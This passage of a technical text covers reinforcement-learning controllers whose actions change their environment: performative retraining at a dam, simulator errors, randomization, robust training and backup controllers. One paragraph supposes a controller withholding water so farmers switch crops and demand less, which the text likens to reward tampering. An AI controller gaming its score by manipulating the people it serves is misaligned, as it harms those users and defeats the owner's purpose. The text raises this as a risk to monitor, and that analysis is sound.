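With a response of 0.5, the gap between the release and 30 halves every season. At a release of 30, demand is 25 and the margin is exactly 5, so retraining changes nothing. With a response of 1.2, every increase in the release produces a larger increase in demand, and the releases grow without limit. In practice, the river's limited supply would end this growth. With an average inflow of 30 units a day, as in the earlier three-day trace, the releases would exceed the inflow from the third season on.

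The strength of the response also determines where the releases settle. For a response *a* between 0 and 1, the stable release is 20 + 5/(1 − a), which is about 27 for a response of 0.3, 45 for 0.8 and 70 for 0.9. When the response is strong, a small error in estimating it leads to a large error in the forecast.

#### The condition for convergence

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if:

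ε < γ/β

The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The curvature γ is the least rate at which the loss curves upward around its minimum (it is not the discount factor here). The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change with the parameters or the data. If G(θ) is the model that retraining produces after the firm deploys θ, then:

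‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ε(β/γ) ‖θ − θ′‖

When the factor ε(β/γ) is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two starting models closer together, so all starting models converge to the same point. At the dam, choosing the release with the desired margin is the same as minimizing ½(release − demand − 5)². For this loss, β and γ are both 1, so the condition is that the response ε is below 1.

The proof requires all three properties, and Perdomo and colleagues give examples where retraining fails if any one is missing. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) shows that γ/β is also a sharp threshold for retraining by small gradient steps. A survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), still presents the condition as the basic guarantee for repeated retraining.

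The condition excludes many practical rewards. The dam reward described earlier subtracts a fixed amount for each spilled or surplus unit, so its loss is made of straight lines, with no curvature. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, retraining with a straight-line loss jumps between −1 and 1 forever, however weak the response is.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that there may be no stable model when the surroundings respond suddenly, as they often do when decision makers act on whether a prediction exceeds a threshold. For example, farmers who receive at least 25 units a day might fill their ponds and need only 15 the next season, while those who receive less need 30. A controller that releases the amount most recently demanded will then alternate between 30 and 15, because no release equals the demand it causes. The wheat and rice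 example has two stable releases, 22 and 34, and retraining stays at whichever one it reaches first.

Perdomo and colleagues also assume that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. This assumption fails for farmers who have planted an orchard, because their demand depends on past seasons as well as the current policy.

#### Stable and optimal releases

Suppose each released unit also costs 1, so that the loss becomes ½(release − demand − 5)² + release. For any given demand, the best release is then demand plus 4. With a response of 0.5, retraining settles at a release of 28 and a demand of 24, for a loss of 28.5. The optimal release is 26, which would lower demand to 23 and the loss to 28. If the firm deployed 26 and then retrained, the next policy would release 27, and later ones would move back toward 28.

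Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two solutions can't be more than 2Lε/γ apart, where *L* bounds how fast the loss changes with the data. If users respond weakly, the firm loses little by choosing the stable solution.

The optimal policy saves water partly by reducing people's demand for it. The owner may welcome that in a dry valley, but it can go badly wrong if the reward only penalizes unmet demand. A controller that anticipates the farmers' response could withhold water for one season so that they give up water-intensive crops and ask for less in later years. This resembles reward tampering, since the controller improves its score by changing the people whose needs the score measures. The firm should therefore track harvests as well as shortages.

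### When the policy changes the rules of the environment

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends these ideas to policies. Deploying a policy π produces a Markov decision process M(π), whose rewards and transition probabilities may both depend on π. A policy is stable if no other policy would earn more reward in the process it produces. A policy is optimal if it earns the most reward when every policy is evaluated in the process that policy itself produces.

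They show the difference with a single state and two actions. If the policy chooses action *a* with probability θ, then *a* earns ½ − εθ and *b* earns ½ + εθ. Always choosing *b* is stable and earns ½ per step. Choosing *a* 25% of the time raises the value of *b* enough to earn ½ + ε/8 on average. With ε = 0.2, that is 0.525, a gain of 5%. Ordinary retraining would not find this better policy, because *b* always looks like the better action.

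A change in the transition probabilities makes the problem harder than prediction, because it changes which states a policy can reach. The program also gets data about the new environment only from the policy it has just run. If it always keeps the dam's water level at 40 or above, the records contain no evidence of how users would behave during a shortage.

#### A guarantee with a high price

Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the program also subtracts a penalty of (λ/2)‖d‖², where *d* lists how often the policy takes each action in each state. The penalty gives the problem the curvature that it would otherwise lack. Its weight has to satisfy:

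λ > 12 S^1.5 (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

*S* is the number of states, γ is again the discount factor, and ε_r and ε_p are the sensitivities of the rewards and the transition probabilities.

For a toy dam with nine levels, three releases, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities at only 0.01, this theorem guarantees that retraining converges only if λ exceeds 1.5 million. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, the total reward can't exceed 10, while the penalty is at least 2.8 million. The program would learn to spread its actions evenly, and the reward would hardly affect what it learned. Retraining may converge with a much smaller penalty, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

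#### Newer results

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that earlier methods aim only for a stable policy, and it looks for an algorithm that reaches the optimal one. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, notes that methods aiming for the optimal policy need further conditions on the problem.

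Mandal drops the limit on sensitivity and lets the program draw one policy at random from a mixture at the start of each episode. Farina and Perdomo had shown that, in prediction, a mixture of models can be stable without that limit. Mandal distinguishes two kinds of stability for reinforcement learning. A mixture is *globally* stable if no other policy would do better in the environments that the mixture produces. It is *locally* stable if no improvement is visible from the states that its own policies visit.

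An algorithm that adjusts the action probabilities separately in each state reaches local stability even if the surroundings respond abruptly. After *T* rounds, the remaining gap is of order 1/√T. But Mandal constructs a problem in which one mixture is perfectly locally stable, yet every mixture falls short of global stability by a fixed amount. Global stability can be approximately achieved if the transition probabilities can change only within a limited range, but part of the gap then remains however long the program runs.

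These results assume that the surroundings respond to the policy drawn for each episode and not to the mixture as a whole. This assumption is doubtful at the dam, because farmers choose crops based on what they expect over several years and would probably respond to the whole pattern of generous and tight seasons.

### Could the program simply learn how farmers respond?

Ordinary reinforcement learning already allows actions to change the next state, so an engineer could add the farmers' crops to the state and let the program learn how they respond. One could object that this makes the theory unnecessary. Perdomo and colleagues agree that any problem of their kind can be written as a reinforcement learning problem, although this loses some of the structure that makes it easier to analyze.

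The objection is right in principle. If the simulator contained an accurate model of the farmers, standard training would look for a policy that takes their response into account. But such a model is hard to get because the dam produces one observation of the farmers' response per season. Ten years with two growing seasons each would give only 20 observations, some of them from droughts or years with unusual crop prices.

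The discount factor also has to be high enough for the controller to take the response into account. With daily steps, a change in demand 180 days ahead has almost no weight at a discount factor of 0.9, but a weight of 0.84 at 0.999. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* argues that neither a long nor a short horizon is good in itself. A controller with a short horizon ignores its effect on farmers, while one with a long horizon may learn to influence their decisions. If the owner doesn't want the controller to influence what people plant, a short horizon is a reasonable safeguard, provided that somebody else monitors the long-term effects.

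### A hundred cars near Nashville

Traffic is a field test in which people respond within seconds. INFORMS's *Massive CAV Experiment in Nashville Pits Machine Learning against Traffic Jams* (2023) explains that one driver's light tap on the brakes can ripple back through a line of cars and create a jam with no visible cause. An automated car can damp the wave by leaving a gap and keeping a steadier speed. Whether this works depends on the surrounding drivers, who may follow smoothly or cut into the gap.

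In earlier experiments on single-lane ring roads, one partly automated car could reduce the waves effectively, according to Ameli, Work and colleagues (2024) in *Designing, simulating, and performing the 100-AV field test for the CIRCLES consortium*. The rings had no exits or lane changes, so the experiments did not show how drivers on a busy highway would respond.

The CIRCLES consortium tested automated vehicles for smoothing traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville in the week of November 14, 2022, putting 100 vehicles into the morning rush hour on five days. Some of their controllers came from mathematical models of traffic and others from AI methods, including reinforcement learning. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes the test site, where almost 300 cameras on more than 40 poles record over 150,000 vehicles a day. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (2024)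 calls the test the largest of its kind as of 2023.

*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* (2025) describes a two-layer control system in which a speed planner worked with a controller in each car. The cars differed in which sensor data they shared and which commands they accepted, and the team tried most combinations before the main test.

*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the learned controller cut fuel use by more than 15% in simulations with large stop-and-go waves. On the highway, energy savings around the controlled vehicles were 15 to 20%, according to brainai-pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of the researchers' own account.

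The similar figures suggest that the simulated drivers behaved enough like real ones for the method to work. But the comparison is loose, because the simulation figure is for large waves, while the highway figure is for traffic near the controlled cars during a week in which the team tested several controllers. Traffic also varies from morning to morning, so five days provide few clean comparisons with ordinary driving.

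Engineers can partly avoid modeling other drivers in such a simulator. The cars ahead of a controlled car mostly react to what is in front of them, so their recorded speeds are a fair substitute for a model. The cars behind need a model of how people follow and change lanes. Recorded speeds are a less suitable substitute when many cars carry the controller, because the car ahead may itself be following one of those cars.

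The five-morning trial was also too short to detect slow responses. If the highway flowed better for months, some commuters might leave home later or switch from other roads, which would undo part of the gain. Regular drivers might also learn that controlled cars leave gaps and start cutting in more often. A company that wanted to deploy the controller permanently would need to keep measuring traffic for much longer.

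### What the designer can do

#### Model the response

The firm can add the farmers to its simulator and treat the strength of their response as an uncertain number. It should then train and test the controller over a plausible range, such as 0.3 to 0.8, and include at least one test above 1. Interviews and records from other valleys can narrow the range.

*Aligning Learning and Endogenous Decision-Making* warns that a program which optimizes over a learned response tends to pick decisions far from past data, where the learned model predicts poorly. For example, a shop might choose a price it has never charged because the model wrongly predicts strong sales at that price. The paper's method keeps all the models that fit the past data well and picks the decision whose worst predicted result across those models is best. In tests on pricing and choosing product assortments, this did better than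 predicting demand first and then optimizing.

At the dam, models that make similar predictions for releases between 18 and 22 units may differ widely for a release of 35. The method would therefore favor releases close to those the operators have already tried, unless all the models predict a large gain from going beyond them. This caution is sensible, but it means the firm learns little about larger releases.

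#### Change the policy slowly

The firm can move only a fifth of the way toward each retrained policy every season, instead of adopting it in full. With a response of 1.2, the release in the sixth season is then 25.4 units instead of 57.2. The release still grows, because each step raises demand by more than it raises the release, but the firm has several more years to notice.

Changing a controller gradually can stop the swings that arise when its surroundings respond too strongly in the opposite direction. Suppose that users store water, so that demand falls by 1.2 units for each extra unit released. Full retraining each season gives releases of 20, 25, 19, 26.2 and 17.6, which swing more widely each time. If the release moves only a fifth of the way to the retrained value each season, it settles at about 22.3. Setting the release to the average demand of the last two seasons also works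 here, but it doesn't stop the runaway growth that occurs when demand rises by 1.2 units for each extra unit released.

*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) gives a more general result for retraining on data from several deployments. The guarantee holds up to a sensitivity about a third higher with data from the latest two deployments than with data from only the latest one. With data from more than five, it covers fewer cases than with one.

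#### Run a trial

A firm can measure the response directly in a trial by varying the release on purpose. Suppose a water authority runs eight similar dams, each with a normal demand of 20 units. It picks four at random, raises their releases to 24 for a season and leaves the others at 20. If the true response is 0.5, demand at the first four should rise by about 2 units.

One season may not be enough to estimate the response. If demand varies between dams with a standard deviation of 2 units, the difference between the two group averages has a standard error of 2√(1/4 + 1/4), or about 1.4. Dividing by the 4-unit change in release gives a standard error of 0.35 for the response. With so few dams, a typical 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.4 to 1.4, which includes both a harmless response and a runaway one. A larger increase in the release would give a more precise estimate but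 would be riskier if the response turned out to be strong.

The comparison can also mislead if the two groups affect each other. Extra rice from the first four valleys might lower the price, leading farmers in the other four to plant less. The trial would then overstate the response. Farmers may also ignore a change they know will end in a few months, in which case the trial would understate their response to a permanent policy.

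#### Limit the actions

A cap on the release stops demand from growing without limit, even if the firm doesn't know how strong the response is. It works best if the firm sets it early. With a response of 1.2 and a cap of 35 units, demand climbs to 38 and users are 3 units short every day, because the earlier releases led them to plant more than the dam can support. With a cap of 22, they are 0.4 units short.

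The firm could go further and ask the owner to announce a fixed allotment, such as 22 units a day for the next five years, before planting. Farmers would then have less reason to judge their future supply by last season's releases, and the controller would decide only how to spread the water over the season. But users would get no extra water in a wet year, even if the reservoir were full.

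## Differences between the simulator and the real plant

A policy trained in a simulator learns how the simulated plant reacts to its actions. If the real plant reacts more strongly or more slowly, each action has a slightly different effect from the one the policy learned, and the controller responds to that effect with another action. An error in the plant model is therefore inside the feedback loop, where the controller's own actions can amplify it, whereas a disturbance such as rain comes from outside the loop.

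### Why a model error is worse than a disturbance

Suppose *x* is how far a machine is from its target, and it changes at every step as follows:

next x = 1.2x + bu + w

Without control, *x* grows by 20% a step. The controller's action is *u*, and *b* is how strongly the machine responds to it. The disturbance *w* is never larger than 1 in either direction. The simulator uses *b* = 1, and training in it has produced the rule *u* = −*x*. With that rule, the equation becomes:

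next x = (1.2 − b)x + w

The loop factor is 1.2 − *b*, which is 0.2 if *b* really is 1. Each step then removes 80% of *x* and adds at most 1, so *x* eventually stays within 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 of the target. A disturbance twice as large would double that limit to 2.5, but it could not make *x* grow forever.

If the true *b* is 2.3, the loop factor is −1.1. The controller overcorrects at every step, so a starting error of 1 becomes −1.1, then 1.21, then −1.33. After 24 steps the error is about ten times its original size, even with no disturbance. If *b* is only 0.1, the loop factor is 1.1, and *x* grows because the corrections are too weak. The loop is stable only for *b* between 0.2 and 2.2.

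| True *b* | Loop factor | Eventual limit on *x* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 5 |
| 2.1 | −0.9 | 10 |
| 2.3 | −1.1 | None |

As the table shows, a model error does harm well before the loop becomes unstable. At *b* = 2, the same disturbance can push *x* four times as far as at *b* = 1.

Some simulator errors act like disturbances. If a reservoir loses 2 units a day through its floor and the simulator leaves this out, the error is the same whatever the controller does. The value of *b* does not depend on the action either, but the effect of an error in it is (*b* − 1)*u*, which grows with the action.

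#### The small-gain idea

The engineer usually doesn't know the true *b*, but can work out how large an error the loop tolerates. Write the true response as *b* = 1 + Δ. The machine then receives the push that the simulator predicts plus an extra push of Δ*u*. The effect of an extra push of size *e* travels around the loop:

1. The push enters in the same place as the disturbance, so it can move *x* by at most 1.25*e*.
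2. The controller responds with an action of the same size as *x*, which is at most 1.25*e*.
3. The model error turns that action into a new extra push of at most 1.25|Δ|*e*.

If 1.25|Δ| is below 1, each trip around the loop adds less than the one before, and the total stays finite. This is the small-gain theorem, by which a feedback loop is stable if the gains around it multiply to less than 1. Here it guarantees stability for |Δ| below 0.8, or *b* between 0.2 and 1.8.

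The true upper limit is 2.2, so the guarantee is pessimistic. It uses only the size of the error, not its sign or timing, so it also covers delayed errors. For example, if the extra push is 1.1 times the command and arrives immediately, the loop factor is −0.9 and *x* settles. If the same push arrives one step late, *x* grows without limit, so a test without the delay would miss the failure.

How much error a loop tolerates also depends on the plant. A reservoir tolerates fairly large errors because a deviation in its level doesn't grow by itself. If the dam's controller releases the usual amount plus the entire excess above 60 units, the level would swing more widely each day only if the gates passed more than twice the intended water.

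#### Wrong forecasts and a wrong battery

*Microgrid Control Under Uncertainty*, by Halev, Liu and Liu, compares the two kinds of error on a simulated microgrid (a small local power network) with solar panels, a battery and a connection to the main grid. One controller uses *model predictive control*. Every hour it uses a model and a forecast to plan the cheapest schedule for the next 24 hours, then carries out only the first hour. The other controller is learned. The table gives their costs over about four months, in thousands of dollars.

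| Error | Planner | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| None | 352 | 356 |
| Forecasts 10% off | 352 | 365 |
| Battery efficiency set too high | 364 | 358 |
| Battery efficiency set too low | 352 | 358 |
| Battery wears out, model doesn't | 401 | 372 |

Forecast errors raised the planner's cost very little because it makes a new plan every hour, but an error in its battery model carries over into each new plan. With the worn battery, the planner's cost was higher than the 384 incurred by a simple fixed rule with a sound battery.

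The learned controller's advantage in the last row may reflect better information, since it apparently trained on the battery's actual behavior while the planner had only the wrong figure. A controller trained on a simulated battery that never wears out would probably have the same problem as the planner.

### Six remedies

The firm can reduce its uncertainty about the plant or build a controller that tolerates that uncertainty, and most projects need some of each.

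| Remedy | Effect on the uncertainty | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the plant | Reduces it | Test time, some risk to the plant |
| Randomize the simulator | Tolerates it | Slower or less precise control |
| Train for the worst case | Tolerates it | More training, sometimes too much caution |
| Fit corrections from real data | Reduces it | Real operation with good instruments |
| Adapt in operation | Reduces it while running | Behavior that changes after testing |
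| Hand over to a backup | Tolerates it | A second controller and a trusted safe range |

### Measuring the plant

In the one-line example, an engineer can estimate *b* by applying a known push *u* and observing the next *x*. The estimate is (next *x* − 1.2*x*)/*u*, which is off by *w*/*u*. With a push of 1, the error can be as large as 1, which makes the estimate useless here. With a push of 10, the error is at most 0.1, but the push moves the machine about 10 units from its target. Many small pushes keep the machine closer to its target and also work if the disturbances average out to zero, but they take longer.

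Measurements can go out of date. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing drone whose camera sat on a flexible mount, so its angle shifted after crashes and repairs. The competition allowed no external tracking system, so after a crash the team flew the track with one of its safer controllers and calculated where the gates should have appeared in each image. It then adjusted the assumed camera angle until the predicted gates overlapped the observed ones as closely as possible. This method can measure a plant without extra instruments, provided that the plant contains objects of known size and position.

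Good measurements don't help with effects that the simulator's equations leave out. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) estimated the thrust, drag and motor response of two small racing drones from manual flights, then trained a controller for each drone using exactly those values. In simulation, both controllers flew fast and rarely crashed. On the real drones, both controllers stopped passing through the gates early in each flight.

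### Randomizing the simulator

*Domain randomization* means changing the simulator's parameters from one training episode to the next. The policy then has to work for a range of plants, which the designer hopes includes the real one.

Suppose the engineer knows only that *b* lies between 0.5 and 2.3. The rule *u* = −*x* fails at the top of that range, so the program searches for a better *k* in *u* = −*kx*. If it samples *b* uniformly from the range and minimizes the average squared loop factor, it gets a *k* of about 0.75. This rule is stable for every *b* in the range, but it is less precise when *b* is 1, where the limit on *x* rises from 1.25 to 1.8.

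The product *bk* has to stay between 0.2 and 2.2, so no single fixed *k* works if the largest possible *b* is 11 or more times the smallest. A fixed *k* also fails if the engineer isn't sure of the sign of *b*, for example because someone may have wired a motor backwards.

Ferede and colleagues tested how much randomization a real drone needs. They randomly varied each measured parameter by up to ±10%, ±20% or ±30%. They flew each controller in three 12-second flights around a figure-eight course of seven gates. The table gives averages for the smaller drone.

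| Randomization | Reward in simulation | Reward in flight | Gates passed in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81 | 8 | 5–7 |
| 10% | 78 | 60 | 38–39 |
| 20% | 70 | 56 | 35–36 |
| 30% | 61 | 54 | 37 |

The controller that performed best in simulation performed worst in real flight. The gap between simulated and real reward shrank from 73 points to 7 as the randomization increased. The firm can use this gap as a diagnostic, since a controller that loses most of its reward on the real plant probably depends on details of the simulator. The flights tested only one controller at each level of randomization, so chance variation in training may explain some of the smaller differences.

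A network trained on a much wider range that included both drones could fly both, although the larger drone had about twice the thrust for its weight. It passed 31 gates on the smaller drone, compared with 38 or 39 for the best specialized network. In simulation, the specialized networks crashed almost every time they flew the other drone, even those trained with 30% randomization, because the two ranges didn't overlap. Randomization gives little protection if the real plant lies well outside the training range.

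#### Against human champions

Bahnam and colleagues used wide randomization to win a drone race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. Their drone had one camera and a motion sensor, and its controller was a small network that sent commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. The drone beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. It flew at up to 100 km/h, and its best time for two laps of the 11-gate course was 16.56 seconds.

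The team trained six networks, most with 40 or 50% randomization on nearly every parameter. On the fastest lap, the forces and motor speeds differed substantially from the simulator's basic model, sometimes by more than 30%, but the drone still finished. The most reliable network took about 23 seconds and completed 88% of its 43 flights. Most of its failures came from the hardware or development work.

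The simulator predicted the real finishing times well but was less reliable for crashes. It didn't model errors in the drone's camera-based position estimates, and those errors caused some of the real crashes. A firm should therefore check which results its simulator has predicted correctly. A simulator that predicts a dam's average water level correctly may still be wrong about how often the dam overflows.

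### Training for the worst case

Randomization usually optimizes average performance over the range, so a policy can have a high average and still perform badly on an unusual plant. Worst-case training, also called robust training, optimizes performance on the least favorable plant the designer considers possible.

In the one-line example, the worst-case rule makes the loop factor equally large at both ends of the range, so *k* is about 0.86.

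| Rule | Limit on *x* if *b* = 0.5 | If *b* = 1 | If *b* = 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, *k* = 1 | 3.3 | 1.25 | None |
| Best on average, *k* = 0.75 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Best in the worst case, *k* = 0.86 | 4.3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The worst-case rule lowers the largest limit from 5.7 to 4.5, but it does worse than the average rule when *b* is 2.3. The better choice depends on whether the owner cares more about typical performance or the worst plant.

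When a plant is too complicated for anyone to find the worst case with a formula, a second program can learn to look for it. Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) tried this on a simulated power grid with 36 substations and 59 lines in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*. The controller, which had won an earlier competition, rearranged connections to prevent blackouts. The second program, the attacker, could cut one line every 50 steps and earned reward when the controller did badly. Cutting a line changes the plant, because power then flows differently after every later action.

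The table shows how many five-minute steps the grid survived, out of a maximum of 864, or three days.

| Controller trained against | No attack | Random cuts | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 738 | 65 | 46 |
| Random cuts | 746 | 102 | 24 |
| Learned attacker | 864 | 308 | 333 |

Training against the learned attacker extended survival under random cuts from about five hours to about a day. The controller also did better when nobody attacked, because the attacks in training had exposed it to difficult situations. Training against random cuts helped much less, and may have made the controller more vulnerable to deliberate ones.

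The attacker stayed fixed while the controller trained. A new attacker trained against the improved controller might find other weak points, so the 333-step result isn't guaranteed to hold. The attacker also couldn't cut lines whose loss would have caused an immediate blackout.

#### Robust training without an attacker

The designer can also build pessimism into the learning formula. *Distributionally robust* training optimizes the controller for the worst of all environments whose probabilities are within a distance *ρ* of the simulator's.

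Yeh (2026), in *Learning Decision-Focused Uncertainty Representations*, tested two versions on building heating and cooling, with a separate learned controller for each zone of the building. In the simpler version, the next state follows the simulator with probability 1 − *ρ* and could otherwise be anything. If the worst possible state is worth nothing, the value that the program learns for an action becomes:

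reward + γ(1 − ρ) × expected value of the next state

In this version, *ρ* has the same effect as a lower discount factor. With *γ* = 0.99 and *ρ* = 0.1, the effective discount factor is 0.891 per step. This is a crude form of caution because it reduces the weight of all later rewards, regardless of which states are dangerous. The second version moves up to *ρ* of the probability from good next states to bad ones, so its effect depends on how the outcomes differ.

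Yeh trained the controllers in one climate and season and tested them in others. When both changed, the second version raised the normalized reward from 0.44 to 0.63 with one learning method, from 0.48 to 0.52 with another, and from 0.65 to 0.73 with a third. The standard errors were between 0.03 and 0.07, so the gain from 0.48 to 0.52 could be due to chance. The simpler version gained less in all three cases. When only the season changed, the second version improved the reward by 2 to 6%.

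These tests changed the weather, which heating controllers can't affect, so they are better evidence about unfamiliar disturbances than about a building whose walls lose heat faster than the simulator assumes. The method covers both in principle, because it allows any change in the next state's probabilities.

#### Testing with false measurements

Measurement errors can also affect the control loop. If a sensor reads 10% too high, the rule *u* = −*x* applies 1.1 times the intended correction, which has the same effect as increasing *b* by 10%.

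Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested a power-grid controller this way. They changed the measurements that it received but left the simulated grid alone. Each test averaged 35 runs of up to 8,064 steps, or four weeks. They used three programs to produce the false measurements:

- A random program imitated ordinary faults, such as a missing reading, that lasted half an hour on average.
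- A second program shifted every reading at every step by up to 10%, in the direction that made the controller's best action look worse.
- A third used reinforcement learning to choose when to interfere and how.

With the first two programs, the controller kept more than 90% of its usual reward and survival time in most settings, but with the third it kept less than 30% of each. The learned program changed about 53 of the controller's actions per 1,000 steps, compared with 6 to 34 for the random program and fewer than 2 for the 10% shifts.

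The third program could also replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number, while the second could only make small changes, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from good timing. Still, the result shows that a controller can pass weeks of tests with random faults and have serious weaknesses. A firm that reports only random tests has therefore probably overstated its controller's robustness.

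Random tests can also miss problems that don't show up in the total reward. With random faults, the controller needed more actions to reach a similar total, so it earned much less reward per action. At a dam, the extra actions would add wear to the gates.

### Fitting corrections from real data

Instead of preparing for every possible plant, the firm can run the real one briefly and record where the simulator goes wrong. It then adds the differences to the simulator and trains again:

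next state = simulator's prediction + learned correction

In the one-line example, the records would show that each action has 1.3*u* more effect than predicted, and the program would learn that correction.

The best-known example is Swift, the first autonomous drone to race at the level of human champions. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023) trained its policy in an ordinary simulator, then flew the drone for about 50 seconds while a motion-capture system recorded its exact position. From these records they built two models, one of the forces the simulator had left out and one of the errors in the drone's own position estimates. They added both to the simulator and trained the policy further. Swift then won 15 of 25 races against three champions. It lost four races by hitting the opponent, four by hitting a gate and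 two by being slower.

Swift's developers also compared it with other approaches in simulation. All of them completed the course under ideal conditions. When the dynamics or the measurements differed from those in training, Swift could still finish a lap, but a controller trained with domain randomization couldn't. This result may not contradict the later successes with randomization, because the test added realistic aerodynamic forces to a very simple model, and changing a model's parameters can't fully make up for a missing force. The comparison also depends on how widely the developers randomized their baseline, and they acknowledge that it isn't entirely fair, because only Swift had real data.

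The corrections need little flight time but require accurate instruments, and they apply only to one drone on one track. They describe only the situations in the records, and a retrained policy may take the drone into others. Kaufmann and colleagues checked for this by repeating the process with the retrained policy. The second round changed lap times by only about 0.02 seconds, so one round was enough. A policy that changed more after retraining would need further rounds.

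Drone racing has since become less dependent on such instruments. *On Your Own* (2025) describes a drone that was competitive with a champion pilot in an arena that had no system for recording the drone's true position, and MonoRace won under the same restriction.

The dam firm could fit corrections during the first months of operation, with operators approving each release, but the records from those months would probably not include a flood.

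### Adapting in operation

A controller can also estimate the plant's parameters while it runs. If it acts with *u* = −1 and *x* goes from 1 to −1.1, it can calculate that *b* is 2.3 and weaken its next action. This is the natural way to handle a plant that changes, such as the microgrid's battery as it wears.

The main difficulty is that the disturbance also affects the estimate. With an action of size 1, the example controller's estimate of *b* could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.3. With an action of 0.1, the error could be as large as 10. A controller that holds its machine close to the target makes only small corrections, so it learns little about the plant. If it uses a poor estimate from a calm period, it may react badly to the next large disturbance. The designer can allow updates only after large actions, or limit how far the estimate can move.

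A simple form of adaptation gives the network its own recent actions and states, so it can infer what kind of plant it controls. Ferede and colleagues tried this with their drones, and also tried giving the network the true parameters. Neither clearly improved performance in simulation, even though the true parameters should have been as useful as perfect adaptation. They found this surprising and suggest that longer training or different settings might help. Adaptation therefore can't be assumed to work better than a fixed policy.

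Adaptation also makes testing harder. The firm can test a frozen policy and deploy exactly what it tested. An adapting controller may behave differently after a month, so the firm must also test the adaptation rule, including its response to a faulty sensor.

### Handing over to a backup controller

The firm can let the learned controller run normally and switch to a simple, verified backup controller before anything goes wrong. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) explains how the switch works. The designer defines a safe set of states from which the plant can still stay within its limits. At each step, a monitor predicts the state that the learned controller's action would lead to. If the predicted state is in the safe set, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup controller acts. Another version changes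 the learned action only as much as safety requires.

Suppose *x* must stay between −10 and 10, *b* lies between 0.5 and 2.3, and the backup rule is *u* = −0.75*x*. From any position within the limits, the backup rule brings the size of *x* to at most 8.25, plus a disturbance of 1, so it always keeps *x* in range. Now suppose *x* is 6 and the learned controller chooses *u* = −8. If *b* is 2.3, *x* could reach −12.2, so the monitor rejects that action and applies the backup's action of −4.5. The next *x* then lies between about −4 and 6.

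The guarantee depends on the assumed range of *b*. If the true *b* is 3, the backup's loop factor is −1.05, and *x* can grow past 10 while the backup is in control. A backup therefore protects against a bad learned policy more reliably than against a wrong model of the plant. The firm should verify the backup over a wider range than it expects to need. But a backup that is too cautious takes over often, so the owner gets little benefit from the learned controller.

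Training with the backup in place can also make a policy depend on it. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 policies, with ten seeds for each combination of settings, and evaluated them with and without the backup. In one spacecraft docking task, policies trained with a backup succeeded in 92% of attempts with it and only 34% without it. When each intervention reduced the policy's reward, the success rates were 73% with the backup and 46% without it. In a three-dimensional version of the task with the same penalty, policies did equally well with and without the backup.

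Training without a backup and penalizing every broken safety limit gave the most consistent results. This suits a simulator, where crashes do no damage. The firm can then add the backup at deployment and test the policy with and without it. If performance drops sharply without the backup, the policy needs more training.

At the dam, the backup could be the operators' existing release rule, which would take over when a forecast inflow might push the water level above 75 units. The firm would have to base that threshold on the largest likely inflow and the speed of the gates, because a handover at 79 units could come too late.

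### Does wide randomization make a controller too cautious?

Some engineers object that a controller prepared for many different plants will be mediocre on the one it actually runs, and the evidence partly supports them. In the flights with the smaller drone, raising the randomization from 10% to 30% lowered the reward by 10% and the average speed from 7.1 to 6.4 meters a second. Yeh found a similar pattern in the video game StarCraft II, with noise added to the positions of enemy units. As *ρ* increased, the share of games won rose and then fell, because at large values the robust controllers were too cautious.

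The objection is weaker when the range of randomization is moderate. The drone controller with no randomization was the fastest in simulation but couldn't fly the real course, so it wasn't a real alternative to the slower ones. Robustness also doesn't always reduce performance in normal conditions. The grid controller trained against an attacker did better even on days without attacks.

Designers can also use different randomization widths for different parameters. For their fastest network, Bahnam and colleagues started from a slower one and narrowed the randomization of the main thrust, drag and motor-speed parameters to between 15 and 20%, but kept it at 45 to 50% for most of the others. They also changed the reward and the camera angle, so the extra speed didn't come only from the narrower ranges.

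Theory suggests that caution should reduce performance less as the firm learns more about its plant. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) studies plants with linear equations, like the one-line example, and compares three ways of using *N* measurements to design a controller: treating the estimates as exact, randomization, and worst-case control. With a well-chosen range, randomization eventually approaches the best possible performance as quickly as treating the estimates as exact. Worst-case control has a weaker long-run guarantee, although its error also shrinks as 1/*N*. But it can stabilize the plant with fewer measurements, when the estimates are still rough.

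The firm should therefore measure first, then randomize over whatever remains uncertain, with some margin for effects missing from the simulator. It can choose the width of the randomization by testing several policies on conditions kept out of training, as Yeh did with two other climates. The right amount of caution also depends on how bad a failure would be. A racing team can use a slow, reliable network to check its equipment and risk a crash with a faster one in the final. The owner of a dam can't take that risk, and would reasonably accept a few percent less performance for a controller that still works if the gates respond 30% more strongly than expected.

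## Finding the cause of a failure and recording what stays uncertain

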